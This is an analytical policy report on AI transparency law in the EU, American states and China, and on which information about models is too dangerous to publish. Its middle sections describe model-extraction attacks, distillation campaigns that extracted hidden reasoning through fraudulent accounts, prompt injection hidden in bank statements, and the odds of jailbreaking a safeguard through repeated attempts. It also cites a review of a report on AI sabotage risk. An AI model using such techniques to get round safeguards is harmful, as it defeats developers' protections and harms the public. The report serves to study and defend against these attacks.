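| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Length of training | In days | A range | No |
| Computing power for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy for training, computation in use | Yes | Yes | No |

Builders receive their part of the documentation without asking, but the authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests it, for its own work or on behalf of a national authority. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. Signatories also promise to keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, which would help a regulator investigating an old loan decision.

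The form has no column for the public. Signatories must publish contact details for requests, but Oliver and Bommasani only encourage them to consider releasing some of the information in the form.

The form also leaves out much of what the bank most needs. It has no field for error rates or known weaknesses, and the developer reports its checks for bias in the training data only to the authorities. The bank can ask for more, and signatories promise to supply the information it needs to understand the relevant capabilities and limitations well, normally within 14 days. A bank should therefore send specific questions, such as how often the model misreads figures in scanned documents.

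### Publication duties in American states

California was the first state to require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

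The full text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The minimum contents are modest:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

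A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card with this information is enough. The developer must also publish the framework, which explains, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them and protects unreleased weights. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

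A "catastrophic" risk here is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. The definition excludes discrimination in lending, however many people it affects.

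The threshold of 10^26 operations may become outdated. If a developer trained an equally capable model with fewer operations, it would not have to publish a transparency report for that model. California's legislators anticipated this and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

New York's governor signed an early version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act closely tracks California's law. The two laws have the same thresholds and require the same contents in the transparency report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027.

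New York's law differs partly in requiring large developers to describe their safety practices "in detail". They must also file a statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator, naming contacts and significant owners, and renew it at least every two years. They will pay a levy to fund the office's work. Both states require reports of serious incidents, and both let companies redact sensitive material and file some risk assessments confidentially.

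California's attorney general enforces the state's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and penalties can reach $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Senate text gives private citizens no right to sue under the Act.

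Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits address a weakness in the other two laws, which leave the public to trust most of what a company publishes about itself.

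As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding these state rules, but members had proposed several. A House draft from a Republican and a Democrat would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators later worked on a bill that would override state AI laws, give companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Dozens of other AI bills were before Congress in September. A company preparing for January 2027 can't rely on any of these bills to remove its duties.

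### China's labelling rules

China's government has focused on AI-generated content. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September. The measures add to rules on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (AI-made media) and generative AI. Digital Policy Alert includes those rules in its international comparison.

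Under the 2025 measures, companies that generate content must attach two kinds of label. One is visible or audible, such as a caption on a video. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and includes the company's name or code and a reference number for the content.

Platforms must check the metadata of what users upload. If they find a hidden label, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the content, platforms must mark it as possibly AI-generated. If platforms detect signs of AI, they must mark the content as suspected AI-generated. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

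The EU requires visible labels mainly from professional deployers, so a private person's deepfake can circulate without one. China's labelling rules cover private individuals too, and they require platforms to inspect uploads, which can catch deepfakes that their makers didn't label. These inspections also increase surveillance, as does the hidden label linking each file to the company that produced it. China's rules offer almost nothing to someone refused a loan, because a label shows that AI produced some content but doesn't explain how a system reached a decision.

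### Duties by audience

The next table brings the main duties together. It leaves out Illinois, whose law resembles the other two American ones apart from the audits.

| Audience | EU AI Act | California and New York | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Summary of training content; labels on deepfakes and some public-interest text | Safety frameworks; transparency reports, with risk summaries from large developers | Labels on AI-generated content |
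| User or affected person | Notice of direct AI interaction, emotion recognition or biometric sorting; from December 2027, notice of high-risk systems in decisions; explanations under Article 86 | Only what the public receives, including a way to contact the developer | Labels; terms of service that explain them |
| Deployer or company building on a model | Model documentation; from December 2027, instructions for high-risk systems | Only what the public receives | Terms of service that explain the labels |
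| Regulator | Technical documentation on request | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use; in New York, a statement of ownership and contacts | Information on labelling when a company registers an algorithm or undergoes a security assessment |

The laws serve awareness better than the other three purposes in Principle 1.3. People in the EU now have a right to know when they are talking to a machine, and people in China should see labels on much AI-generated content. EU law will also cover AI used in the workplace and in important decisions, but not for another year.

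The laws promote general understanding of AI unevenly. California's law gives the public information about the risk that a model will help to build a weapon, while the European law covers its training data. Neither requires developers to tell the public how often a model gives wrong medical advice or misreads a bank statement. Many system cards include some results of this kind, but developers publish them voluntarily.

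The laws offer the least help to people who want to understand or challenge an AI output that isn't one of the important decisions the laws list. If a chatbot writes that someone has a criminal record, the text may be labelled as AI-generated, but Articles 13, 50 and 53 don't entitle that person to an explanation of where the claim came from. Older laws sometimes help more. The GDPR covers some automated decisions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, whether or not the lenders use AI.

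### The dispute over binding duties

In the text of SB 53, California's legislators argued that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary because the major developers, though already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, did not all report consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislators used nearly the same words. A law also prevents a company from quietly stopping its reporting when the results become embarrassing. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

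These laws standardise less than the legislators suggested. Each company in California still defines its own danger thresholds and writes its report in its own format, so the reports remain hard to compare. The EU form makes comparison much easier because it specifies units and precision, but the public can't see the answers. By contrast, the HAIP framework is public but voluntary, as the OECD blog post on its overlap with EU law observes.

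The size of the fines also affects how well the duties bind developers. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum of 3% would be $600 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation would be $1 million. The state penalties are too small to deter such a company by themselves, but if it were found to have lied about safety, it could still lose customers or face other lawsuits.

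Critics object first to the burden of compliance. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment only provided more time. The EU's own record lends this some support. The European Commission justified the amendment by citing consultations that revealed problems serious enough to jeopardise key parts of the Act. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) appeared on 20 July, 13 days before companies had to comply with Article 50, which left very little time to redesign a product, especially for a small firm without its own lawyers.

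Delaying the duty also harms people outside the companies. Until December 2027, a bank that buys a scoring system has no right under Article 13 to learn of the system's known errors, and the applicants it refuses will bear some of the consequences. Clearer guidance and simpler forms for small firms would address complaints about cost more precisely than postponing the duty for everyone.

The main objection in the United States is fragmentation. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) describe the Trump administration's efforts to replace a "fragmented patchwork of state laws" with federal legislation. The concern is reasonable in general but fairly weak for frontier developers, because New York's legislators copied most of California's text and a single system card can satisfy both states' publication duties. Differences between continents are harder to manage. A company that operates in California,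 France and China must publish risk summaries for California, document training data for France and label individual files for China.

The criticism that disclosure laws produce paperwork nobody uses is convincing for some duties. A smaller frontier developer can meet California's minimum with half a page listing its website, the release date and the supported languages, which is too little for any reader to judge the model. Chatbot notices may also become so common that people ignore them. The criticism is much weaker for model documentation, since a bank's engineers have a practical reason to read it and can ask follow-up questions. It is partly convincing for documents meant for the AI Office, because developers must prepare them for every covered model but the office sees them only if it requests them.

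## Information about models that is dangerous to publish

California, New York and the voluntary G7 code all let developers leave sensitive material out of the safety documents they publish. Some of this secrecy is necessary because a few readers might use the details to cause serious harm.

Security-sensitive information is information about a model, its safeguards or its developer that would materially help someone steal, attack or misuse the model. The definition includes "materially" because almost any fact helps an attacker slightly. For example, a bank needs to know that a model can read Portuguese documents, but publishing that fact also slightly helps people who forge such documents.

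### Six kinds of sensitive information

| Kind | Who could use it | What for | What the developer can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer protects its model weights | Criminals, foreign intelligence services, dishonest employees | Stealing the model | That it restricts access, and whether an outsider has checked the protection |
| How the safeguards work in detail | People whose requests the safeguards block | Getting the blocked help | Which uses it blocks, and how often the safeguards fail in tests |
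| Unfixed flaws | Anyone hostile who can reach the system | Attacking the system or its users before the repair | A general warning, if users can protect themselves |
| Detailed results on dangerous abilities | People planning serious harm | Learning which steps the model can help with, and sometimes the help itself | Whether the model has crossed a danger threshold |
| Training methods | Rival developers, and groups that want a capable model without safeguards | Building a similar model more cheaply | The purpose of each training stage, and the broad types of data |
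| Test questions and answers | Developers, including the one taking the test | Raising a score without improving the model | What the test covers, the scores, and a few retired questions |

Test questions are unusual because most of them would not help an attacker. They lose their value when a model has seen the answers during training, which can happen by accident because developers collect much of their training text from the public web. A bank might choose a model because it read 200 published sample statements perfectly, not knowing that it had trained on them, and then find that it misreads the bank's own statements.

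Information stays sensitive for different lengths of time. The layout of the computer network that holds a model's weights is sensitive for as long as the developer uses that network, while details of a flaw become much less sensitive once it is fixed. But old reports of flaws can still help criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who appeared to collect reports from companies' bug-bounty programmes while attacking particular targets.

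### Harmless facts that reveal more

Outsiders can combine facts that look harmless separately. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) mentions an attempt to estimate the sizes of models whose sizes were secret. It used their scores on public benchmarks and academic papers that gave both scores and sizes for other models. A developer that publishes its model's benchmark scores therefore gives away a rough idea of the model's size, even if it keeps the size secret.

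Information meant for defenders can also help attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When the researchers used their detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same, which is a reason not to release it publicly.

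If a developer always publishes reassuring results on biological weapons and withholds alarming ones, readers can guess that a missing result was alarming. A safer policy would be to decide in advance which kinds of results to withhold, regardless of what the results are.

### What explanations reveal about a model

Explanations of a model's individual decisions can allow others to reconstruct the model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied explanations based on gradients, which measure how much an output would change if each input changed slightly. A linear model's gradients are its weights, so one explanation reveals all the weights.

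The small credit-scoring model from the earlier example is linear. It starts with a fixed number of points and has one weight each for income, debt payments, missed payments and years as a customer.

An outsider who knew the factors but saw only scores would need the scores of at least five suitably different applicants to work out the model's five numbers. If the bank tells one applicant how many points each factor adds or subtracts per unit, she has four of those numbers and can work out the fifth from her own score. Her factors contribute 220 − 150 − 30 + 20 = 60 points and she scored 360, so the starting points must be 300.

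Copying a neural network requires more explanations, but still far fewer than an outsider might expect. For a simple network with two layers, Milli and colleagues proved that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to *h* log *h*, where *h* is the number of units in the middle layer, regardless of the number of inputs. With predictions alone, the number needed grows with *h* multiplied by the number of inputs, which is much larger for data such as images. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports their result for a network trained on images of handwritten digits. A copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 ordinary predictions. For two larger image models, explanations reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

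Each counterfactual explanation reveals less, but it shows where a decision changes. The bank in the example could tell its refused applicant that she needed €160 less in monthly debt payments or €400 more in monthly income. Both changes close the same gap, so she can work out that a euro of debt counts two and a half times as much as a euro of income. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyses this kind of leak mathematically and notes that it had received little attention. It also cites research on whether explanations can reveal that a particular person's record was in the training data, which is a privacy problem even if nobody copies the model.

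These risks do not justify refusing an applicant an explanation. Milli and colleagues were concerned about a company's automated service that answers repeated requests for explanations and lets an outsider choose the inputs. An applicant who asks once, about her own loan, learns something useful to her and usually very little about the rest of a complex model. The bank could limit repeated requests and round its figures. It may have to accept that people will work out a four-factor formula, and check applicants' documents well enough that knowing the formula does not help a fraudster.

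### What ordinary outputs reveal

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that outsiders could recover part of a commercial language model without any explanations, using only the paid interface that other customers used to send it requests.

The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. The internal list might contain 2,000 numbers and the list of scores 100,000. Because the scores are all calculated from the shorter list, they cannot vary independently, and the pattern among them reveals the shorter list's length. In six tests of this method on open models, the estimated length was within one of the correct value five times. In the sixth test, the estimate was 757 for a model with a published length of 768, because the model effectively used only 757 of those numbers.

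The researchers recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, apart from some mathematical ambiguity. For the newer gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the length of the list of numbers that feeds into the last layer, and estimated that recovering the layer itself would cost less than $2,000. They got OpenAI's approval beforehand, told the other services they knew to be vulnerable, and deleted the data from the attack. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder to repeat.

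Nobody could run a copy of the model from one stolen layer, so the direct harm was small. The leak came from options in the interface that let developers see and adjust the model's word scores. OpenAI and Google could restrict those options once they knew about the problem, but they cannot stop a model from giving answers, which is what customers pay for.

### Copying a model from its answers

An outsider can reproduce much of what a model does without recovering any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the practice becomes contentious when a company secretly distills a competitor's model.

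Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

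In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave these totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

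The periods differ, so the totals are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, over three times Moonshot's average. The other two companies were SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of buying transcripts from resellers, and MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of running a reselling service through a shell company.

Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests. The customers may not have known which company's model was answering them and receiving their data, which is basic information about the service.

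The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) support the main accusation. In a joint advisory in September, they named six companies and described copying as the core of the companies' development strategy. All of the companies except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report.

Chinese critics see the accusations as an attempt to hold back competitors. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who calls them a "kick away the ladder" tactic and points out that distillation is common across the industry. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Tian is right that distillation is common, but that does not answer the claims about fake accounts and stolen payment details.

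Outsiders can't fully check those claims. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Publishing all of this would let others examine the evidence, but it would also show the companies which traces to hide next time. The agencies' advisory makes it more likely that large-scale copying took place. It is harder to establish how much of the resulting models' ability comes from Claude and how much from their developers' own work.

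### Why developers withhold raw reasoning

A model's answers are more useful for training another model if they come with the reasoning behind them. This is one reason several developers no longer show users everything a model writes before it answers.

OpenAI chose not to show users the raw reasoning of its o1 models when it announced them in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It also did not want to show users reasoning that it had not trained to follow its rules. The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes this explanation in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the last reason to mean that the model should be able to think about those rules without exposing steps that might break them.

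Anthropic moved in the same direction more gradually. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. For the Claude 4 models, a separate model summarized the reasoning, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact the sales team. According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation, users never see the raw reasoning. Developers receive an encrypted copy, which they send back so that the model can continue a long task.

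Copiers found ways around the encryption, so Anthropic tightened the rules again. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company now checks whether the earlier parts of a conversation are unchanged before it accepts the encrypted reasoning. The check applies to every account that uses the programming interface on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several other models. It also affects honest developers, some of whom have to rebuild software that shortens or edits long conversations. Until then, they can drop the affected reasoning, but the model may produce more text as a result, which raises their costs.

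Anthropic gives a safety reason for these measures as well as a commercial one. A copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. In Anthropic's own research, distillation also helped models gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. If this finding holds, filtering out questions about weapons would not be enough to prevent a copy from learning to help with them.

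Critics reply that the hidden text is valuable to people other than copiers. A Social Science Research Council blog post, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), argues that access to this text determines whether the people who depend on a model, and the auditors who examine it, can understand the model at all. As the hint experiments showed, written reasoning often omits what influenced an answer, so publishing it would not give a refused applicant the true reasons for a decision. But an auditor could still use it to find mistakes that a summary might leave out, such as the model calling a hospital bill a monthly debt.

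Customers also pay for reasoning they can't read. According to Amazon Web Services' guide *Extended thinking*, they are "charged for the full thinking tokens" (the pieces of text the model produced), regardless of the summary's length. They can't directly check the amount.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect copying, which would be worse for transparency than hiding text. Altering responses might well spoil a copier's training data. But detection systems make mistakes, and a hospital or bank wrongly suspected of copying would receive altered answers without knowing it. Openly refusing to answer, or asking the customer to verify their identity, would avoid that risk.

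### A test for deciding what to publish

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the gradual release that followed "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for reporting a flaw to someone who can fix it, although OpenAI was not doing that. Critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built their own version and published it, partly to show that withholding the original was futile.

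Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides of the debate over publishing AI research relied too heavily on comparisons with other fields. They proposed comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

Publication adds little danger if attackers would have found the information anyway, by working it out or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude from this reasoning the chance that another research group will publish the same thing, because otherwise every group could use the others as an excuse. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

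For publication to be dangerous, attackers must also be able to use the information. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. A paper mainly helps experts, working code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

Defenders need a remedy that works and is cheap to distribute. A software company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every customer over the internet. But when a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, building owners had no cheap remedy, because fixing it would have meant replacing the locks by hand. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often resembles the lock problem. Criminals who imitate a chief executive's voice exploit people's trust in familiar voices, which a software update can't fix.

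### A worked example

Suppose a security researcher is deciding whether to publish two items about a loan screening system. The first is a general warning that instructions hidden in bank statements can mislead such systems, with advice on how banks can detect them. The second is the exact wording that gets past one developer's safeguards, a weakness that has no reliable fix.

In this example, which uses invented figures, 100 fraudsters would use either item if they knew about it and had the skill. Each would cause €10,000 of harm unless a bank or the developer stopped them, and neither would do so unless the item was published.

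| | General warning | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters who would find out anyway | 80 | 10 |
| Share with the skill to use it | 50% | 90% |
| Share of attacks stopped after publication | 70% | 20% |
| Harm without publication | 80 × 50% × €10,000 = €400,000 | 10 × 90% × €10,000 = €90,000 |
| Harm with publication | 100 × 50% × 30% × €10,000 = €150,000 | 100 × 90% × 80% × €10,000 = €720,000 |
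| Effect of publishing | €250,000 less harm | €630,000 more harm |

The researcher should publish the warning but withhold the wording. The warning would be worth publishing even if banks would have stopped half of the attacks without it, because the harm without publication would then be €200,000, still more than €150,000.

Under these assumptions, publishing reduces harm when *s* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of attackers who would find out anyway and *s* is the share of attacks that defenders stop after publication. Defenders would have to stop more than 20% of attacks for publishing the warning to reduce harm, and more than 90% for publishing the exact wording.

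The rule omits the share of people with the skill to use the information, because the example assumes that this share is the same among those who discover the information themselves and those who read about it. In reality, the discoverers are usually more skilled. If none of the new readers could use the information, publishing it would create no new attackers, and any help to defenders would be a gain.

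Besides publishing or staying silent, the researcher could give the exact wording only to the developer. If the developer could then stop the same 20% of attacks, the harm would fall from €90,000 to €72,000. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise recommend comparing several ways of disclosing information, including sharing it with a limited group.

Their test has limits that a developer should not exploit. It covers deliberate misuse but leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and the ability to hold laboratories accountable. A negative result is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not settle whether to publish. The inputs are also guesses, and a developer that wants secrecy can easily guess that few attackers already know the information.

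### Whether secrecy protects a model

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew how it worked. Only the key had to be secret, and users could change the key if they lost it. Security specialists still follow this principle, and they use "security through obscurity" to describe systems that depend on keeping their design secret. They also prefer openness because more people can look for mistakes in a public design.

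The principle suits protecting model weights. A developer can use well-known encryption and strict access controls, keep the passwords and keys secret, and replace them after a breach. Hiding the layout of its network would be a weak substitute. Anthropic, writing about hacked companies, says AI now helps attackers understand unusual systems quickly, so obscurity protects those systems much less than it once did.

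A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is different because it has no key. The developer trains the model on examples, and the model refuses most similar requests, but nobody can list in advance every wording that will get around the refusals. Suppose a safeguard lets through one in 10,000 attempts. Someone who makes 20,000 independent attempts has about an 86% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9999^20,000). If that person publishes the successful wording, others may succeed on their first attempt.

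In one of the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported, a company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the company used those techniques on a larger scale. Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. The attackers succeeded although Anthropic had not published the weaknesses, which supports Kerckhoffs's principle. But finding the weaknesses took thousands of attempts, and a published list would have saved the attackers that work.

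Developers can repair some model safeguards. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI corrected the weakness that SecureBio had found in an early version. Companies can also repair the ordinary software around a model, such as its filters and account checks. Repairs are least dependable for behaviour the model has learned, because training it to refuse one wording of a request may not make it refuse a similar one. Open-weight models are the hardest to repair, since the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

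Kerckhoffs's principle is advice about how to design a system and does not oblige anyone to publish the design. A developer can test its safeguards against people who know exactly how they work, and still keep the details private to slow down everyone else. It should publish the result of that test so the public can judge whether the safeguards depend on secrecy.

### Security claims and commercial secrets

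Developers often cite both security and competition as reasons for withholding the same information. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training method and dataset construction, citing both "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". In the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the G7 governments likewise ask developers to guard against insider threats with the same protections they use for their most valuable trade secrets.

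Developers can have both security and commercial reasons for secrecy. Model weights are dangerous in the wrong hands and are also among a developer's most valuable assets, so securing them protects both the public and the shareholders. But a developer gains commercially from secrecy whether or not the security reason is sound, and outsiders usually can't check that reason because they would need to see the information to judge how dangerous it is.

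Anyone deciding whether information about a model is too dangerous to publish can ask who would be harmed by its publication. Publishing the exact wording that defeats a safeguard could harm the public. Publishing a model's error rate on scanned bank statements would mainly harm its sales. The names of training datasets would interest competitors, and perhaps copyright holders with a reason to sue, but would usually do little to help someone build a weapon. The size of a model falls in between. Carlini and colleagues thought that learning a model's dimensions might slightly help future attacks, which is a real but small security reason to withhold them.

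It also helps to ask whether the developer would show the information to someone who is neither a competitor nor an attacker, such as a regulator who has promised confidentiality. A developer that refuses should have to explain how that reader could cause harm.

Developers have the strongest case for secrecy when publication can't be undone and could do great harm. A company can publish a result later if it proves harmless, but it can't withdraw one that has already helped someone build a weapon. Developers also often know more than outsiders about current attacks. Critics argue that a company can use this knowledge to present embarrassing or commercially awkward facts as dangerous, and that customers and the public are harmed by what they don't learn.

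Developers have a good argument against publishing all of their models' raw reasoning, given the scale of the copying that Anthropic and the American agencies describe. The argument is much weaker against showing it to independent auditors, who could examine samples without being able to collect millions of exchanges. Anthropic accepted that it could share the full text with some outsiders when it offered it through its sales team in 2025. An auditor checking how a model makes decisions about loans or medical care has at least as good a claim to see that text as a large customer does.

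## Disclosing sensitive information to a limited audience

A developer that can't safely publish a test result in full can still publish part of it, or show all of it to an auditor or regulator. Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different levels of detail, with the most sensitive material going to the fewest people. Developers and governments use several methods, some much better tested than others.

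| Method | Who sees the detail | What the public gets | Maturity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction with reasons | The developer, and anyone it shows the original | The rest of the document, and why something is missing | In California law since January 2026 |
| Confidential filing | A regulator | A summary, or nothing | In force in the EU and California, with little public evidence of results |
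| Outside evaluators | A small team under contract | The team's conclusions and some evidence | Pilots, most of them a few months old |
| Summary results | The developer | A rate, a range or a verdict | Routine in system cards |
| Delayed publication | Whoever needs the information first | The detail, later | Routine for software flaws, improvised for model tests |
| Sharing among developers | Other developers | Very little | Under a formal agreement since March 2025 |
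| Cryptographic proof | Nobody outside the developer | Proof that a stated calculation took place | Mostly research |

### Redaction with reasons

California's SB 53 lets developers redact parts of the safety frameworks and transparency reports it requires them to publish. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security as the permitted grounds. The law also allows redactions that other laws require. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and its justification in the published version, as far as they can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

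A useful description of a redaction would be "we have removed two paragraphs on how our filters recognise requests about pathogens, because they would help people evade the filters". Readers would then know what kind of information is missing and could ask whether the reason fits. They would learn almost nothing from "removed for safety". Developers don't need approval before redacting, but they must keep the original, so an investigator can later compare the two versions.

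An outsider who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions can check the reasons for the redactions sooner. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did this for Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed with the company.

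Anthropic redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. Overall, it found that publishing the five passages would not have greatly improved the public's understanding of the risk. METR's assessment is far more reassuring than the company's own word, and Anthropic did not have to publish its secrets to obtain it.

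New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, by contrast, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code does not require them to indicate what they omitted. The summary of a model report should still describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms.

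A European reader may therefore receive a summary that doesn't show what was left out, while a Californian reader can at least see where text is missing. The EU code compensates for this by giving a regulator the full text.

### Filing in confidence with a regulator

Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must normally supply a report on each new model covered by the safety chapter by the time they release it. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and includes the test results behind that judgement. The AI Office can also demand further information and, if that is insufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

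Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the law to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may request only the information that is strictly necessary, and they must secure it against attack and delete it once they no longer need it.

Under California's narrower rule, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

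The public learns little from either kind of filing except that a regulator has the document. It must trust the regulator to read the file, understand it and act. The AI Office must assess reports from several developers whose own safety teams are large and well paid. If it lacks the staff to find a weak argument on page 150, the filing protects nobody, and the developer can still tell customers that it has shown everything to the authorities. Independent experts help the office assess these reports, but each one is another person who could leak them.

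Regulators also get hacked. In 2016 intruders broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and took companies' unpublished earnings reports. The commission alleged in a 2019 complaint that traders used them to make at least $4.1 million. A regulator holding every leading developer's detailed safety reports in one place would be an even more attractive target. For the most dangerous material, such as wording that defeats a safeguard, officials could inspect the original on the developer's premises and keep only their notes.

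Public bodies need the company's consent to see sensitive material if they have no legal right to it. In November 2026 the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about redactions in a METR report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report or the missing information, because these were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

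A parliamentary committee isn't a rival developer, so the stated reason applies to it only if its members or staff might leak the information. That risk is real, but a supervised reading room would reduce it. The letter doesn't include an offer of one.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the information to outside evaluators, who share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

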